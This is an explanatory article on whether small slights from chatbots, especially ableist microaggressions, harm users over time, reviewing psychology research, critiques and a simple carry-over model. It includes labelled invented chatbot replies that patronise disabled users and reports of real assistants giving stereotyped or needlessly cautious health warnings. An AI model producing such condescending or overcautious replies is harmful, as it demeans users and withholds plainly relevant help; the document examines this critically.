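# Microaggressions by chatbots: whether small slights from AI systems harm users over time

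## What is a microaggression, and what would one look like in a chatbot's reply?

A microaggression is a brief, often unintended remark or act that conveys a demeaning message about a group the target belongs to. Telling a Black colleague that she is "so articulate" is a standard example, because the compliment implies surprise. Psychologists who study such remarks argue that each one does little damage, but that many of them over time cause distress and weaken a person's sense of belonging. Most of this research is about how people treat one another. Replies from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also sound pitying, condescending or surprised at a user's competence, and a person who uses a chatbot every day may meet such replies repeatedly. Whether they wear people down in the same way is a separate question.

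### Where the idea comes from

The Harvard psychiatrist Chester Pierce introduced the term "microaggression" in 1970. In an essay quoted in Merriam-Webster's *Microaggression*, he contrasted the micro-aggression with "a gross, dramatic, obvious macro-aggression such as lynching". The prefix describes the size of a single act. Pierce's view of the total harm was a psychiatrist's judgement, not a measurement. In a passage that Wells reproduces in an article on the term, he granted that one offence may be fairly innocuous, but held that incessant blows have a cumulative effect "of an unimaginable magnitude".

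The term took hold in psychology and counselling much later, after *Racial Microaggressions in Everyday Life* (Sue, Capodilupo and colleagues, 2007) defined racial microaggressions as everyday indignities, "whether intentional or unintentional", that communicate slights and insults to people of colour. The paper sorted them into three forms. A microassault is explicit and usually deliberate, as when a waiter knowingly serves a white customer ahead of a customer of colour. A microinsult is a rude or demeaning message that the speaker often does not notice sending. Asking an employee of colour "How did you get your job?" can be one, since it suggests they were not hired on merit. A microinvalidation denies or dismisses someone's identity or experience, as when people keep complimenting the English of Asian Americans born in the United States.

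The concept of a microaggression can reasonably be extended to chatbots. The 2007 definition does not require intention, and the source need not be a person speaking, since Sue and colleagues count an office whose decorations leave out a visitor's racial group. Sue's later position is harder to apply to a chatbot. According to Teachers College, Columbia University's *Weighing Our Words*, Sue holds that microaggressions differ from ordinary rudeness because they are continual, remind people of their second-class status and echo past injustices, and that only members of the dominant group can commit them. A chatbot belongs to no group, but it learned its phrasing from people who do, and a user who has heard the same remark from strangers for thirty years may well be reminded of them.

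### The four ableist domains

Disability offers the clearest test cases, partly because pity and surprise at competence are familiar forms of ableism, meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. *Ableist microaggressions scale* (Conover, 2015) describes the main instrument, the Ableist Microaggressions Scale, which was developed with 1,392 people with physical disabilities. Conover ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, on the answers of 559 of them. This produced 20 questions in four groups, and the other 833 people's answers fitted the same grouping. Respondents rate how often each thing has happened to them in their lifetime, from 0 (never) to 5 (very frequently), so totals run from 0 to 100. A score therefore reflects a person's memory of how they have been treated, not a count of the slights in any particular month.

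The table sets out the four domains. All the requests and replies in it are invented.

| Domain | What it conveys | Invented request and chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | You cannot manage without help | A blind user wants a packing list for a week in Lisbon. "Travelling alone could be a lot for you. Is there a relative who could come along and take care of things?" |
| Minimization | You are exaggerating, or not really disabled | A user with a chronic fatigue condition wants help wording a request for shorter shifts. "Everyone gets tired! Before asking for special treatment, try an earlier bedtime." |
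| Denial of personhood | Your disability is all there is to you, and your mind must be impaired too | A wheelchair user asks about a penalty clause in a mortgage contract. "Since you use a wheelchair, I'll keep this really simple. A mortgage is money a bank lends you for a house." |
| Otherization | You fall outside normal human life | A deaf user wants ideas for a first date. "How inspiring that you're putting yourself out there! Does your date know what they'd be taking on?" |

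The traveller's question about luggage doesn't suggest any difficulty with travelling alone, but the reply assumes they can't do it. The second reply treats a medical condition as ordinary tiredness and an accommodation at work as a favour. The mortgage reply infers that the user has limited mental ability because they can't walk. The dating reply opens with praise but may be the worst of the four, because it treats an ordinary evening out as an act of courage and the user as a burden. Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, list the suggestion that disabled people should not date among the typical forms of otherization.

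A friendly remark can still be a microaggression. *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism* describes ableism as ranging from pity, paternalistic protection and unwarranted praise to hate speech and violence. Chatbots are usually polite, so any slights they produce are likely to fall at the kind-sounding end of that range.

Disabled people report such slights from other people. Cook, Deroche and Ong analysed comments from 90 disabled adults who had just filled in Conover's scale. One wrote that people speak to the commenter's companion instead (helplessness). Relatives asked a person who could not climb the stairs into a restaurant, "are you trying to make a point?" (minimization). The domains are not always easy to tell apart, though. Two researchers sorted the comments independently and agreed only 56% of the time in the main round, before they discussed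 their differences. Anyone who wants to label thousands of chatbot replies will have the same problem.

Real chatbot replies can come close to the invented ones. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve disabled adults. One was a writer with multiple sclerosis whose biographical note described an author "with" the disease. An AI writing assistant proposed "despite having" it. The writer, who is proud to be disabled, called the chatbot answers they had received ableist. Another participant had told the assistant that they have muscular dystrophy, but when they mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested they get up and take a walk. That participant was irritated, but described such lapses as a waste of time more than a comment on disability. Someone else might take the same kind of reply as proof that nobody listens, so whether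 a careless error counts as a slight depends partly on who receives it.

### Slights, patronising replies and open abuse

A slight is a single low-severity act or reply that disparages or patronises someone, whether or not it concerns group membership. It helps to distinguish three things a chatbot may do to a user. It may slight them because of a group they belong to, as in the table. It may also patronise them for reasons unrelated to any group, by treating them as less capable, informed or stable than the conversation gives reason to think. For example, an accountant who asks about a depreciation formula might be told, "Don't worry, numbers can be scary!" Finally, the chatbot may abuse them openly, with insults or threats.

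Strictly speaking, only a slight based on group membership is a microaggression. The discussion of harm here also covers patronising replies, since people can tire of condescension whatever its origin. It excludes open abuse, which is not subtle and can hurt without being repeated. The microassault does not fit neatly into this division because it is explicit but still classed as a microaggression. Sue and colleagues set it aside to concentrate on the unintended forms.

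It is often impossible to tell from a single incident whether group membership had anything to do with it, because the incident can't be repeated with different people. Sue describes boarding a small plane with an African American colleague. Three white men boarded later and sat in front of them, and the flight attendant then asked Sue and the colleague to move to the back to balance the weight. Both thought the request was racial, and the attendant was indignant at the idea.

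A researcher can come close to rerunning an exchange with a chatbot by sending the same request many times, with and without a mention of disability, and comparing the answers. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) did this for autism in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* and found that disclosure shifted the advice towards avoiding social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. Some autistic interviewees found this affirming and others found it infantilising. Researchers can therefore test whether a chatbot's slight is based on the user's group or is general condescension, which is often a matter of opinion when the slight comes from a person. A user sees only one reply, so is no better placed to tell the difference than Sue was on the plane.

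### How a model slights someone without meaning to

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing and picks up the assumptions in it. Developers then tune the model, largely on people's ratings of its answers. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary on existing studies, argue that tuning reduces openly stated bias but leaves covert bias in place. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that tuning can even increase covert bias. In ambiguous contexts, their tuned models, unlike the untuned ones, did not represent race in the early stages of processing, which probably kept the safeguards from activating.

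Models also refuse flattering stereotypes less often than hostile ones. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI gave seven models fill-in-the-blank sentences about social groups. On caste, the models declined 8.7% of the sentences with a negative description and only 1.0% of those with a positive one. The sentences were artificial templates, so the results show associations the models have learned, not what they tell users. But a filter that blocks insults and allows compliments protects poorly against slights, since many slights are compliments. Human ratings may make this worse, because a rater who has never been pitied could easily score a pitying answer as kind, though this is conjecture.

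Two further causes have more to do with the individual user. One is that developers train models to be cautious about health and safety, and a warning that suits most people can be wrong for a particular user. In interviews by Taheri and colleagues, a chatbot advised one participant who cannot stand not to stand up too quickly, even though the participant had named the condition responsible. The participant guessed that the company wanted protection from liability. The other cause is that many chatbots now store facts users disclosed in earlier conversations and can bring them up where they are irrelevant. After one person mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning, every reminder to drink water came with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap.

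### Reading the numbers

Studies of slights and distress report their results as effect sizes, such as the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. If r is 0.3, slights statistically account for 9% of the variation in distress (0.3 squared), but this doesn't establish whether slights cause distress, distress causes slights, or something else causes both.

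The usual measure for comparing two groups is d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. Suppose people with a patronising chatbot average 46 on a wellbeing questionnaire, people with a respectful one average 50, and the standard deviation is 10. Then d is 0.4. In small samples d comes out slightly too large, and the measure g corrects for this. A d of 0.4 becomes a g of 0.38 with ten people in each group, but the two are practically equal with hundreds. By a common rule of thumb, a d or g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The corresponding values for r are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

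It matters just as much whether a study compares different people or the same person at different times. Imagine that Ana gets one slight from her chatbot on some days and three on others, and rates her distress at 2 out of 10 every day. Ben gets six or eight a day, and his distress is always 6. Ben gets more slights than Ana and is more distressed, which is a between-person difference. But neither of them is more distressed on days with more slights, so the within-person change is zero. Perhaps Ben is lonely, which makes him unhappy and also keeps him talking to the chatbot for hours, so he gets more slights. Researchers who survey each person only once can't tell whether this is the explanation or the slights made him miserable.

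Following the same person over time rules out stable differences such as Ben's loneliness, but it does not show whether the slights cause the distress. Someone who is already upset may write things that prompt cautious, patronising answers. Randomly assigning who receives the slights deals with both problems.

### What has to be true for the claim of harm

Small slights from chatbots harm people over time only if four things are all true, and each needs its own evidence.

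1. Slights occur. Chatbots have to produce them in ordinary use, often enough to matter. Exposure means the number or rate of slights a person receives in a period, including any they fail to notice.
2. Users register them. A reply that someone takes for sound advice does not sting. It may still cost them something (an autistic user who skips a party on a chatbot's recommendation has lost the party), but that is a different injury from distress.
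3. They hurt. The participant with the bottle caps noticed the advice every time and simply scrolled past it. Most of the complaints that Taheri and colleagues heard were of this sort, annoyance more than injury, with the writer who has multiple sclerosis as the exception.
4. The hurt lasts or adds up. If Monday's irritation has gone by Tuesday, a year of slights is a year of brief irritations. A cumulative effect is harm beyond the passing effect of the latest slight. It could arise because some of one day's distress is still there the next day, which is called carry-over, or because each slight leaves a person more sensitive to the one after. Pierce's claim in 1970 was about this link.

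## Do ableist microaggressions cause distress and weaken belonging?

In several surveys, disabled adults who reported more ableist microaggressions also tended to report more anxiety and depression. Reviews covering other groups have found links of about the same strength. It is much less clear that the microaggressions cause the distress, because the surveys of disabled people measured both at the same time, and a distressed person may notice or remember more slights. The evidence on belonging comes mostly from interviews and focus groups.

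### Surveys of disabled adults

Research on ableist microaggressions is recent. Deroche, Ong and Cook trace it to a 2010 study by Keller and Galgay, who held two focus groups with a total of twelve disabled people and identified eight kinds of microaggression. Researchers began using questionnaires later.

Kattari (2018), in *Development of the Ableist Microaggression Scale*, wrote 110 questions with help from 13 people with ties to disability, then cut them to 65 after surveying 984 adults. Disabled respondents averaged 2.52 on the final scale and non-disabled respondents 1.48. The gap is larger than either group's standard deviation, so the scale clearly detects something that disabled people report and others mostly don't.

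Kattari then gave the scale to 311 disabled adults, along with an 18-question mental health inventory on which a higher score means better health. The two correlated at −0.19, so microaggressions statistically accounted for a little under 4% of the variation in mental health. The correlations were similar for separate parts of the inventory, at −0.15 for depression, −0.19 for anxiety and −0.24 for behavioural control. Some respondents' disability was itself a mental illness, which could raise their distress whatever anyone said to them. Kattari reran the analysis without those people and the correlations went up, so mental illness among the respondents doesn't explain the link in this sample.

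*Ableist microaggressions and psychological distress among adults with disabilities* (Serpas and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of 995 disabled adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. People who had experienced more microaggressions over their lifetimes had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them. The statistical models explained 18% to 23% of the variation in distress, compared with Kattari's 4%. But the higher figures include variation explained by those other differences, so the share due to microaggressions alone must be smaller.

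The link was stronger among people whose disabilities were less visible. Perhaps disbelief hurts more than pity, since someone with a hidden condition often has to persuade others that it exists. Or more of the hidden disabilities may have been psychiatric, with distress as part of the condition. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

*Disability Characteristics and Ableist Microaggression Experiences Among Aging Adults With Disabilities* (Serpas, Zettel-Watson and colleagues, 2023), one of two smaller studies of older people, surveyed 236 adults aged 45 to 70 and found a link that only just reached statistical significance. Its f², which measures how much a variable adds to a prediction, was 0.02, the usual threshold for a small effect. Here too the link varied with visibility, and was strongest among the older respondents whose disabilities were less visible.

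Serpas, Ignacio and Cherry (2025), in *Disability-Based Microaggressions, Social Support, and Psychological Distress in Aging Adults with Disabilities*, surveyed 243 people aged 40 to 70 to test whether supportive friends and family reduce the distress associated with microaggressions. Respondents who reported more microaggressions were more anxious, and social support made no detectable difference to that link. A sample of this size could easily miss a protective effect, because it takes many more people to show that a link varies than to show that it exists. The result for depression is unusable as published, because the abstract calls it non-significant but gives the same coefficient (0.71) and p-value (0.02) as for anxiety, where it calls them significant. Also, 95.5% of respondents were married, an implausibly high share for a national sample in which more than half reported a psychiatric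 disability.

Meade and Lund (2024), in *The Impact of Ableist Microaggressions on Identity Formation Among Adults With Disabilities*, studied shame and pride instead of mood. They surveyed 267 adults with disabilities, 72% of them women, recruited through Facebook groups, mailing lists and disability organisations. The more participants felt that others presumed them unintelligent, the more ashamed they were of their disability, with a correlation of 0.48.

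The measure of shame undermines this otherwise strong result. Meade and Lund measured shame with a single statement, "I often feel ashamed of my disability", which is also one of the twelve items on their scale of presumed unintelligence, so they correlated the scale with part of itself. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises as items correlate more strongly with one another, was 0.69. For twelve items, this implies an average correlation of about 0.16 between items, and a typical item would then correlate at about 0.48 with the total that includes it. The reported correlation is therefore what one would expect from any ordinary item on the scale, and is no evidence that people feel ashamed because others presume they are unintelligent.

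All five surveys are cross-sectional, meaning each person answered once. They also relied on people's memories, which low mood may well bias. There is even less research on mental illness in particular. Barber, Gronholm and colleagues (2019) screened 1,196 records for *Microaggressions towards people affected by mental health problems* and found twelve empirical studies, only four of them purely quantitative.

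### Belonging

Researchers have mostly studied belonging through interviews. *Online microaggressions strongly impact disabled users* (2022), Cornell University's account of a study by Heung and colleagues, describes interviews with 20 disabled people who were active on social media. They complained most often about patronising comments, such as "You're so inspiring". Other comments were infantilising ("Oh, you live by yourself?"), and some people with invisible disabilities had been accused of lying about them.

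Heung and colleagues sorted the slights into twelve types, including two they had not seen in research on offline life, which were having one's posts ignored and inaccessible design. Belonging came up most directly in relation to inaccessible design. Some interviewees felt unwelcome when people posted photos without the text descriptions that blind users rely on. Dealing with slights took an emotional toll on the interviewees, whether they ignored them, reported them or tried to educate the person responsible. Many took breaks from social media or shared less about themselves.

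Small slights could plausibly weaken people's sense of belonging through this kind of withdrawal, which a questionnaire about mood would miss. But the interviewers asked these volunteers to describe subtle discrimination and its impact on their lives, so their answers show that such harm occurs but not how common it is, and 20 interviews don't support the word "strongly" in Cornell's headline.

In *Walking on eggshells*, a study of disabled people's encounters in accessible parking spaces, a woman called Anna described a man staring at her as she got out of her car. The encounter stayed with her, partly because the man looked so respectable. Other participants had experienced threats, verbal abuse and violence. A stare may upset people who know what can follow it, in which case some of the harm comes from the violence.

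Another study, *Belonging for Women, LGBTQ+ and Black and Ethnically Minoritised People*, draws on focus groups with people with learning disabilities across England. The researchers concluded that ableism underlay feelings of not belonging, and that racism, sexism and homophobia made those feelings worse. They also concluded that belonging and health affect each other. If so, a person who becomes unwell may start to feel excluded without anyone treating them differently, and even a solid correlation between slights and belonging would not show which caused the other.

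In Meade and Lund's survey, people who reported more microaggressions were slightly more likely to agree with the statement "I am proud to be disabled" (a correlation of 0.26). This is one of the few relevant results, and it doesn't fit the idea that slights weaken belonging. The statement was not part of the scale in question, so the result avoids the problem that undermines the finding on shame. Slights may push people towards other disabled people, replacing one kind of belonging with another. Or people who are already proud may be quicker to recognise a slight, which seems at least as likely in a sample drawn from disability groups.

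### How the results compare with those for other groups

Kattari's correlation of 0.19 (ignoring the sign) is typical. *Associations between microaggression and adjustment outcomes* (Lui and Quezada, 2018) pooled 72 samples with 18,718 people and found an average correlation of 0.20 between microaggressions and poorer adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.23. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.16, which means microaggressions accounted for under 3% of the variation in adjustment. The link held for race, sexual orientation and health status, but not for gender.

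Lui and Quezada also compared kinds of microaggression. In the pooled data, microassaults, the explicit kind, were more closely linked to poor adjustment than microinsults and microinvalidations, which are subtler. This is evidence against Sue and colleagues' argument that subtle kinds do more damage because the target is left wondering what happened and whether to object. Chatbots' slights are likely to be subtle and polite, so if the human findings carry over at all, 0.20 is probably too high a starting point.

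Some of the 0.20 association may be due to open hostility rather than subtle slights. People who meet a lot of condescension often meet open hostility too, and Lui and Quezada found very few studies that tried to separate the two. One that did, by Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 187 Black undergraduate women. After the researchers accounted for blatant racism, microaggressions still helped predict anxiety but not depression. Blatant racism was the stronger predictor of both.

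Schmitt and colleagues' much larger review, *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014), covers perceived discrimination of every kind. It combined 328 correlational results from 144,246 people and found an average correlation with wellbeing of −0.23. The correlation was weaker for racism and sexism than for other stigmas. Among studies that followed people over time and adjusted for their initial wellbeing, it was −0.15. The drop suggests that part of the simple correlation reflects how people already felt, but a link remains after the adjustment, which a one-off survey could not have shown. However, "discrimination" in these studies includes losing a job or a flat as well as hearing a clumsy compliment.

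### Lilienfeld's critique

The best-known critic of this research was Scott Lilienfeld, a psychologist at Emory University. Lilienfeld (2017), in *Microaggressions*, accepted that subtle slights happen and that people who report them have worse mental health on average, but he argued that researchers had inferred too much from those facts. He identified five premises behind their work and found negligible support for each.

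Lilienfeld first questioned the premise that the concept is clear enough to study. One study of Black trainee therapists had counted both a supervisor's tough criticism and a supervisor's reluctance to criticise as microaggressions. Elsewhere, researchers had listed both ignoring a minority student's raised hand and praising the student's answer. Lilienfeld conceded that context could explain such pairs, since either act can be condescending, but most questionnaires leave it out. This objection applies to ableism too, as the disagreement between Cook and colleagues' two coders showed.

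Lilienfeld also doubted that most members of a minority take these remarks badly. In *Microaggression Research and Application*, Lilienfeld (2019) later cited a survey of 2,300 Americans by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the polling company YouGov. The survey included seven statements from Sue and colleagues' work. Among Black respondents, 67% found it inoffensive to tell a recent immigrant that they speak good English, as did 77% of Latino respondents. Only one statement, "You are a credit to your race", offended most of them. The survey covered very few of Sue's statements and was not peer-reviewed, but it shows that an expert's list is a poor guide to what people mind. This criticism applies less to Kattari's scale, because people with ties to disability helped write it.

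In 2017 Lilienfeld knew of no evidence for another premise, that people who commit microaggressions are more prejudiced or aggressive than anyone else. Whether they are has little bearing on whether their remarks do harm. A nurse who talks to a wheelchair user's companion instead of the patient may be free of prejudice and still upset the patient.

The remaining two premises are that researchers can measure microaggressions by asking only the targets, and that microaggressions damage mental health. Lilienfeld's main argument concerns both. Some people are prone to worry, irritability and a sense of being wronged, a trait psychologists call negative emotionality. The trait makes people unhappy and inclines them to read ambiguous remarks as hostile. It could therefore produce a correlation between reported slights and distress even if the slights had no effect.

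Suppose two women who use wheelchairs each hear "Good for you!" from strangers ten times in a month. One usually takes it as friendliness and reports two slights. The other, who is anxious by temperament, usually finds it patronising and reports nine. A survey would show that the woman who reported more slights is more anxious, even though both heard the remark equally often. This is more likely with subtler remarks, because they are easier to interpret in different ways. Hardly anyone disagrees about the meaning of a slur, but people can hear "Where were you born?" as either curiosity or exclusion.

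Lilienfeld had some evidence that a general tendency to negative moods matters. Among Black students in one study, it correlated at 0.21 with scores on a microaggression scale. In a study of discrimination more broadly, neuroticism and hostility accounted for 42% of its association with depressive symptoms. Some questionnaires make the problem worse by giving people a higher score if an incident bothered them than if they merely experienced it, so the measure of exposure also partly measures distress.

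He also noted that answers to the different questions in these questionnaires rise and fall together, as they would if respondents' temperaments influenced all their answers. This is puzzling because slights come from many different people in unrelated settings, so there is no obvious reason why someone who has met one kind should have met all the others. Kattari's scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

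The puzzle is less troubling for disability than Lilienfeld's argument suggests. Alpha rises with the number of questions, and Kattari's scale has 65. The survey behind it also mixed disabled with non-disabled people, who differed on nearly everything it asked about. Some disabled people may also attract every kind of slight because strangers can see that they are disabled, for example when they carry a white cane. Kattari found that visibility correlates with the number of microaggressions people report.

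Lilienfeld thought it "more plausible" that microaggressions contribute to distress, though less than researchers had estimated, than that temperament explains the whole link. He also recognized that the usual adjustment for negative emotionality can overcorrect. If years of slights have made someone wary and irritable, adjusting for those traits removes some of the harm from the estimate. He recommended publishing results both with and without the adjustment, and regarded neither as the correct one.

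### Williams's reply

In a reply with the same main title, *Microaggressions* (2019), the psychologist Monnica Williams argued that the term is well defined and that research decisively links microaggressions to prejudice in those who commit them and to mental health in those who receive them.

She had new data on prejudice from Kanter and colleagues, who had asked White students how likely they would be to think or say various things in imagined encounters with Black people. Students who said they were more likely to respond in microaggressive ways scored higher on measures of prejudice, with correlations of roughly 0.4. Lilienfeld called the finding potentially important, and it fills a gap he had identified. But more than half of the individual remarks showed no significant correlation with prejudice. The researchers had also dropped 16 of their original 46 items because Black respondents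 did not rate them as even possibly racist.

Her evidence on temperament is more directly relevant to harm. Williams and colleagues measured negative emotionality alongside racial mistreatment and symptoms of mental illness. In two of three analyses, negative emotionality explained a sizeable part of the association, and perceived microaggressions explained a substantial further part. This is good evidence that temperament doesn't account for the whole link. As Lilienfeld pointed out, though, he had predicted this result, and the measure captured anxiety and moodiness but not the tendency to see hostile intent, which is the part of the trait most likely to matter here.

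Microaggressions helped to predict trauma symptoms even after Williams adjusted for general ethnic discrimination, and she concluded that they are traumatising in their own right. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an adjustment removes only the differences that researchers have measured well. The same data could also arise if people with more symptoms recalled more slights.

In a second reply, *Psychology Cannot Afford to Ignore the Many Harms Caused by Microaggressions*, Williams cited longitudinal studies that connect everyday discrimination with later psychological and medical problems. This is a better argument, because an illness can't cause reports made before it began. But everyday discrimination is a wider category than microaggressions, and a lasting trait could still cause both the reports and the illness.

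The two agreed more on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Replying to three earlier commentaries, Lilienfeld (2017) had said he was open to the possibility that racial slights, "especially when cumulative over lengthy time periods", harm some people's mental health. He wanted studies that followed people over time, measured their personalities properly and asked observers as well as targets.

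### Do the studies measure slights or perceptions of slights?

Cantu, a law professor, and Jussim, a psychologist, raised a more basic objection in *Microaggressions, Questionable Science, and Free Speech* (2021). They asked how much scientific support there is for psychologists' claims about which acts are microaggressions, and answered "not much". In a later essay, *the dubious science of microaggressions*, Jussim gave the example of a questionnaire item about people avoiding the respondent on the street "because of my race", which nobody can answer without guessing at a stranger's reasons.

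Jussim and the Harvard psychologist Richard McNally make the most general version of this objection in *Research on Microaggressions and Their Impacts Assesses Neither Microaggressions nor Their Impacts*. They argue that research in this field measures perceptions of microaggressions, which they compare to asking candidates how many votes they think they got to find out who won an election. They also note that people in a widely cited study reported most of the listed incidents no more than three times in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that microaggressions are constant.

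They are largely right on the main point, but they overstate it. They describe the literature as exclusively about perceptions, yet one team sent trained observers into community college classrooms to count microaggressions by teachers and students. That team did not measure anyone's mental health, so its study is not evidence about harm. They also describe the evidence on impact as entirely cross-sectional, although Lilienfeld had already cited two studies that followed people over time. Even if each type of incident on a long list is rare, the total can still be high. When Ong and colleagues asked Asian Americans about microaggressions every day for two weeks, 78% reported at least one.

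The objection damages the research on disability more for some survey questions than for others. Meade and Lund used the item "Someone asked uninvited questions regarding my disability status", which describes something a bystander could confirm. Their own scale includes "I often feel non-disabled people think I am stupid", which a bystander could not confirm. Scales made up of the first kind of item come closer to measuring exposure, though they still depend on memory.

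Perceptions matter in judging whether people are suffering, because a remark misread as a slight may hurt as much as a real one. Reducing slights should help if distress follows the number a person receives, but it may achieve very little if distress follows a readiness to see slights everywhere. Researchers can hardly ever distinguish these causes using surveys of people's daily lives, because everyday conversations, unlike those with chatbots, leave no record of what was said.

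### What the experiments found

Experiments avoid the problem of temperament because they assign people to receive slights at random, but very few researchers have run them with microaggressions. In Lui and Quezada's review, Lilienfeld found only two studies that randomly assigned people to receive microaggressions or harmless remarks and then asked how they felt. Neither produced a statistically significant effect.

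Two null results are weak evidence of safety, because an experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.25, and smaller ones will usually miss it. Other experiments measured something different, such as how onlookers expect targets to react. In one that Jussim and McNally discuss, 65 graduate students read about workplace incidents and judged how badly the targets would take them. One of the incidents also involved an ethnic slur, which is not a subtle slight.

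Far more experiments have studied discrimination in general. In a 2014 review, Schmitt and colleagues pooled 54 experimental results from 2,640 people and found that the effect on wellbeing depended on what the experimenters had changed. Experiments that altered people's general perception of discrimination, for instance by leading them to think that it is widespread, lowered wellbeing (d = 0.25). Other experiments gave everyone the same sort of bad experience but led some people to blame discrimination and others to blame themselves. Wellbeing was higher among those who blamed discrimination, but the difference (d = 0.06) was indistinguishable from zero.

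Emmer and colleagues (2024) analyzed more data, from 73 studies and 12,097 people, and found that discrimination worsened mental health overall (g = 0.30). The effect was 0.55 when experimenters made discrimination seem pervasive and 0.25 when they staged or described a single event.

A single event had no effect in one review and a modest effect in the other, probably because the comparison groups differed. Suppose an interviewer rejects Priya, who then learns that he dislikes disabled applicants. He also rejects Tom, and tells him that his answers were weak. Lena has a pleasant interview. The figure of 0.06 compares people like Priya with people like Tom. Both were rejected, and Tom has to think less of himself while Priya has met prejudice, so it isn't surprising that they feel about equally bad. Comparing Priya with Lena also includes the effect of being rejected. Experiments that compare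 discrimination with neutral or fair treatment do the same, so they should find larger effects.

The comparison with Lena is more useful for judging chatbots, since the alternative to a patronising reply is normally a respectful one, not another insult. But 0.25 is not an estimate of the effect of one slight, because rejection by a prejudiced interviewer is much worse than an unwanted "How inspiring!"

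The 0.55 measures the effect of coming to believe that prejudice is pervasive, usually in the course of one session, rather than the effect of many slights. A disabled participant might read that most employers look down on people like her and then fill in a questionnaire about her mood, without anyone having slighted her. The result shows that believing prejudice is everywhere can make people feel worse right away. Repeated slights might well lead someone to that belief, but the experiment induces it directly and so doesn't test whether months of slights would produce it.

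Lilienfeld thought it would be neither practical nor ethical for researchers to expose stigmatised people to repeated microaggressions for months. Most of what is known about the effects of repetition therefore comes from studies that follow people who encounter microaggressions in their daily lives.

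## Does the harm build up, or do people recover between slights?

Diary studies of racism suggest that distress after a slight can last into the next day, and surveys repeated over several years link discrimination to later depression. Showing that small slights add up is harder, because distress that lasts into the next day may be gone the day after, and the long-term surveys asked about open insults and exclusion as well as subtler treatment.

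### Four patterns

Suppose a chatbot patronises Ruth, who is deaf, once a day for a year, and each reply upsets her slightly. If she fully recovers by the next morning, December is no worse than January. If she recovers only partly, some of Monday's distress remains when Tuesday's reply arrives. Her distress then builds up over time, levelling off once she recovers as much each day as the new reply adds.

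The strength of each reaction may also change over time. Ruth may come to expect condescension and find each reply more hurtful than the last (sensitisation), or she may learn to skim past it (habituation). Either can happen whether or not the hurt from one reply carries over to the next.

| Pattern | The day after a slight | Reaction to each slight over the months | If the slights stop |
|---|---|---|---|
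| Full recovery | Distress is back to normal | Stays the same | Distress ends within a day |
| Accumulation with partial recovery | Some distress remains | Stays the same | Distress fades over days or weeks |
| Sensitisation | Some or none remains | Grows | Distress fades, but a new slight hurts more than the first one did |
| Habituation | Some or none remains | Shrinks | Little changes, because the slights had almost stopped hurting |

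Most people who take part in diary studies of racism have experienced slights for years before the diary begins. If their distress builds up and then levels off, this has already happened by the time researchers start measuring. Researchers therefore have to infer accumulation from smaller changes, such as whether distress from a bad day carries over to the next.

### A simple model of carry-over

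The simplest model of accumulation is:

D(t) = c D(t−1) + b x(t)

D(t) is a person's distress on day t, in standard deviations above what it would be without slights. Exposure, x(t), is the number of slights that day. The immediate effect, b, is the distress each slight adds. The carry-over, c, is the share of yesterday's distress still present today, which is 0 if people recover fully by the next day and 1 if they never recover.

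Suppose exposure stays at x slights a day. Distress rises at first, but the higher it gets, the more of it fades each night, and eventually it stops changing. Today's distress then equals yesterday's. Call this steady level D, and the equation becomes D = cD + bx. Subtracting cD from both sides gives (1 − c)D = bx, and therefore:

D = b x / (1 − c)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a user receives one slight a day and each adds 0.05 standard deviations of distress. If c, the share of distress that carries over to the next day, is 0.3, distress levels off at 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07. If c is 0.9, the same slights make it level off at 0.05/0.1, or 0.50. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.07 is well below a small effect and 0.50 is a medium one.

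Carry-over also determines how long the build-up takes. With a c of 0.3, distress nearly reaches its ceiling in three days. With a c of 0.9, it reaches 0.26 after a week, 0.39 after two weeks and 0.48 after a month, and once the slights stop, it takes about three weeks to fall from 0.50 to 0.05. An experiment with a single slight would find the same immediate effect of 0.05 in both cases.

In this model, harm levels off as long as people recover at all, so a second year of slights is no worse than the first. The vast cumulative harm that Pierce described would require a c very close to 1 (at 0.99, harm levels off at 5 standard deviations) or slights that hurt more each time. Slights can still do harm even if people recover fully, since ten a day with no carry-over produce the same 0.50 standard deviations of harm as one a day with a carry-over of 0.9.

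Sensitisation raises b, and habituation lowers it. If b grows by 1% with every slight, it doubles after 70 daily slights, and with a carry-over of 0.3 the person's distress rises from 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations. After a year, b would be nearly 38 times its original size and distress would be 2.7 standard deviations, which is implausibly high, so sensitisation can't continue at that rate for long. If b shrinks by 1% with every slight instead, distress falls by half in 70 days and almost to zero in a year. A short study would therefore underestimate the long-term harm to people who sensitise and overestimate it for people who habituate.

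To find out whether b, the daily effect, changes over time, researchers have to measure it at least twice in the same people. *Ethnic–racial discrimination, peer support, and internalizing problems* (2026) uses this design with 165 Asian university students in Canada, who kept diaries for 30 days in each of two periods. Even with this design, someone who has come to expect slights may also notice more of them, which would raise reported exposure without changing b.

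### Same-day and next-day effects

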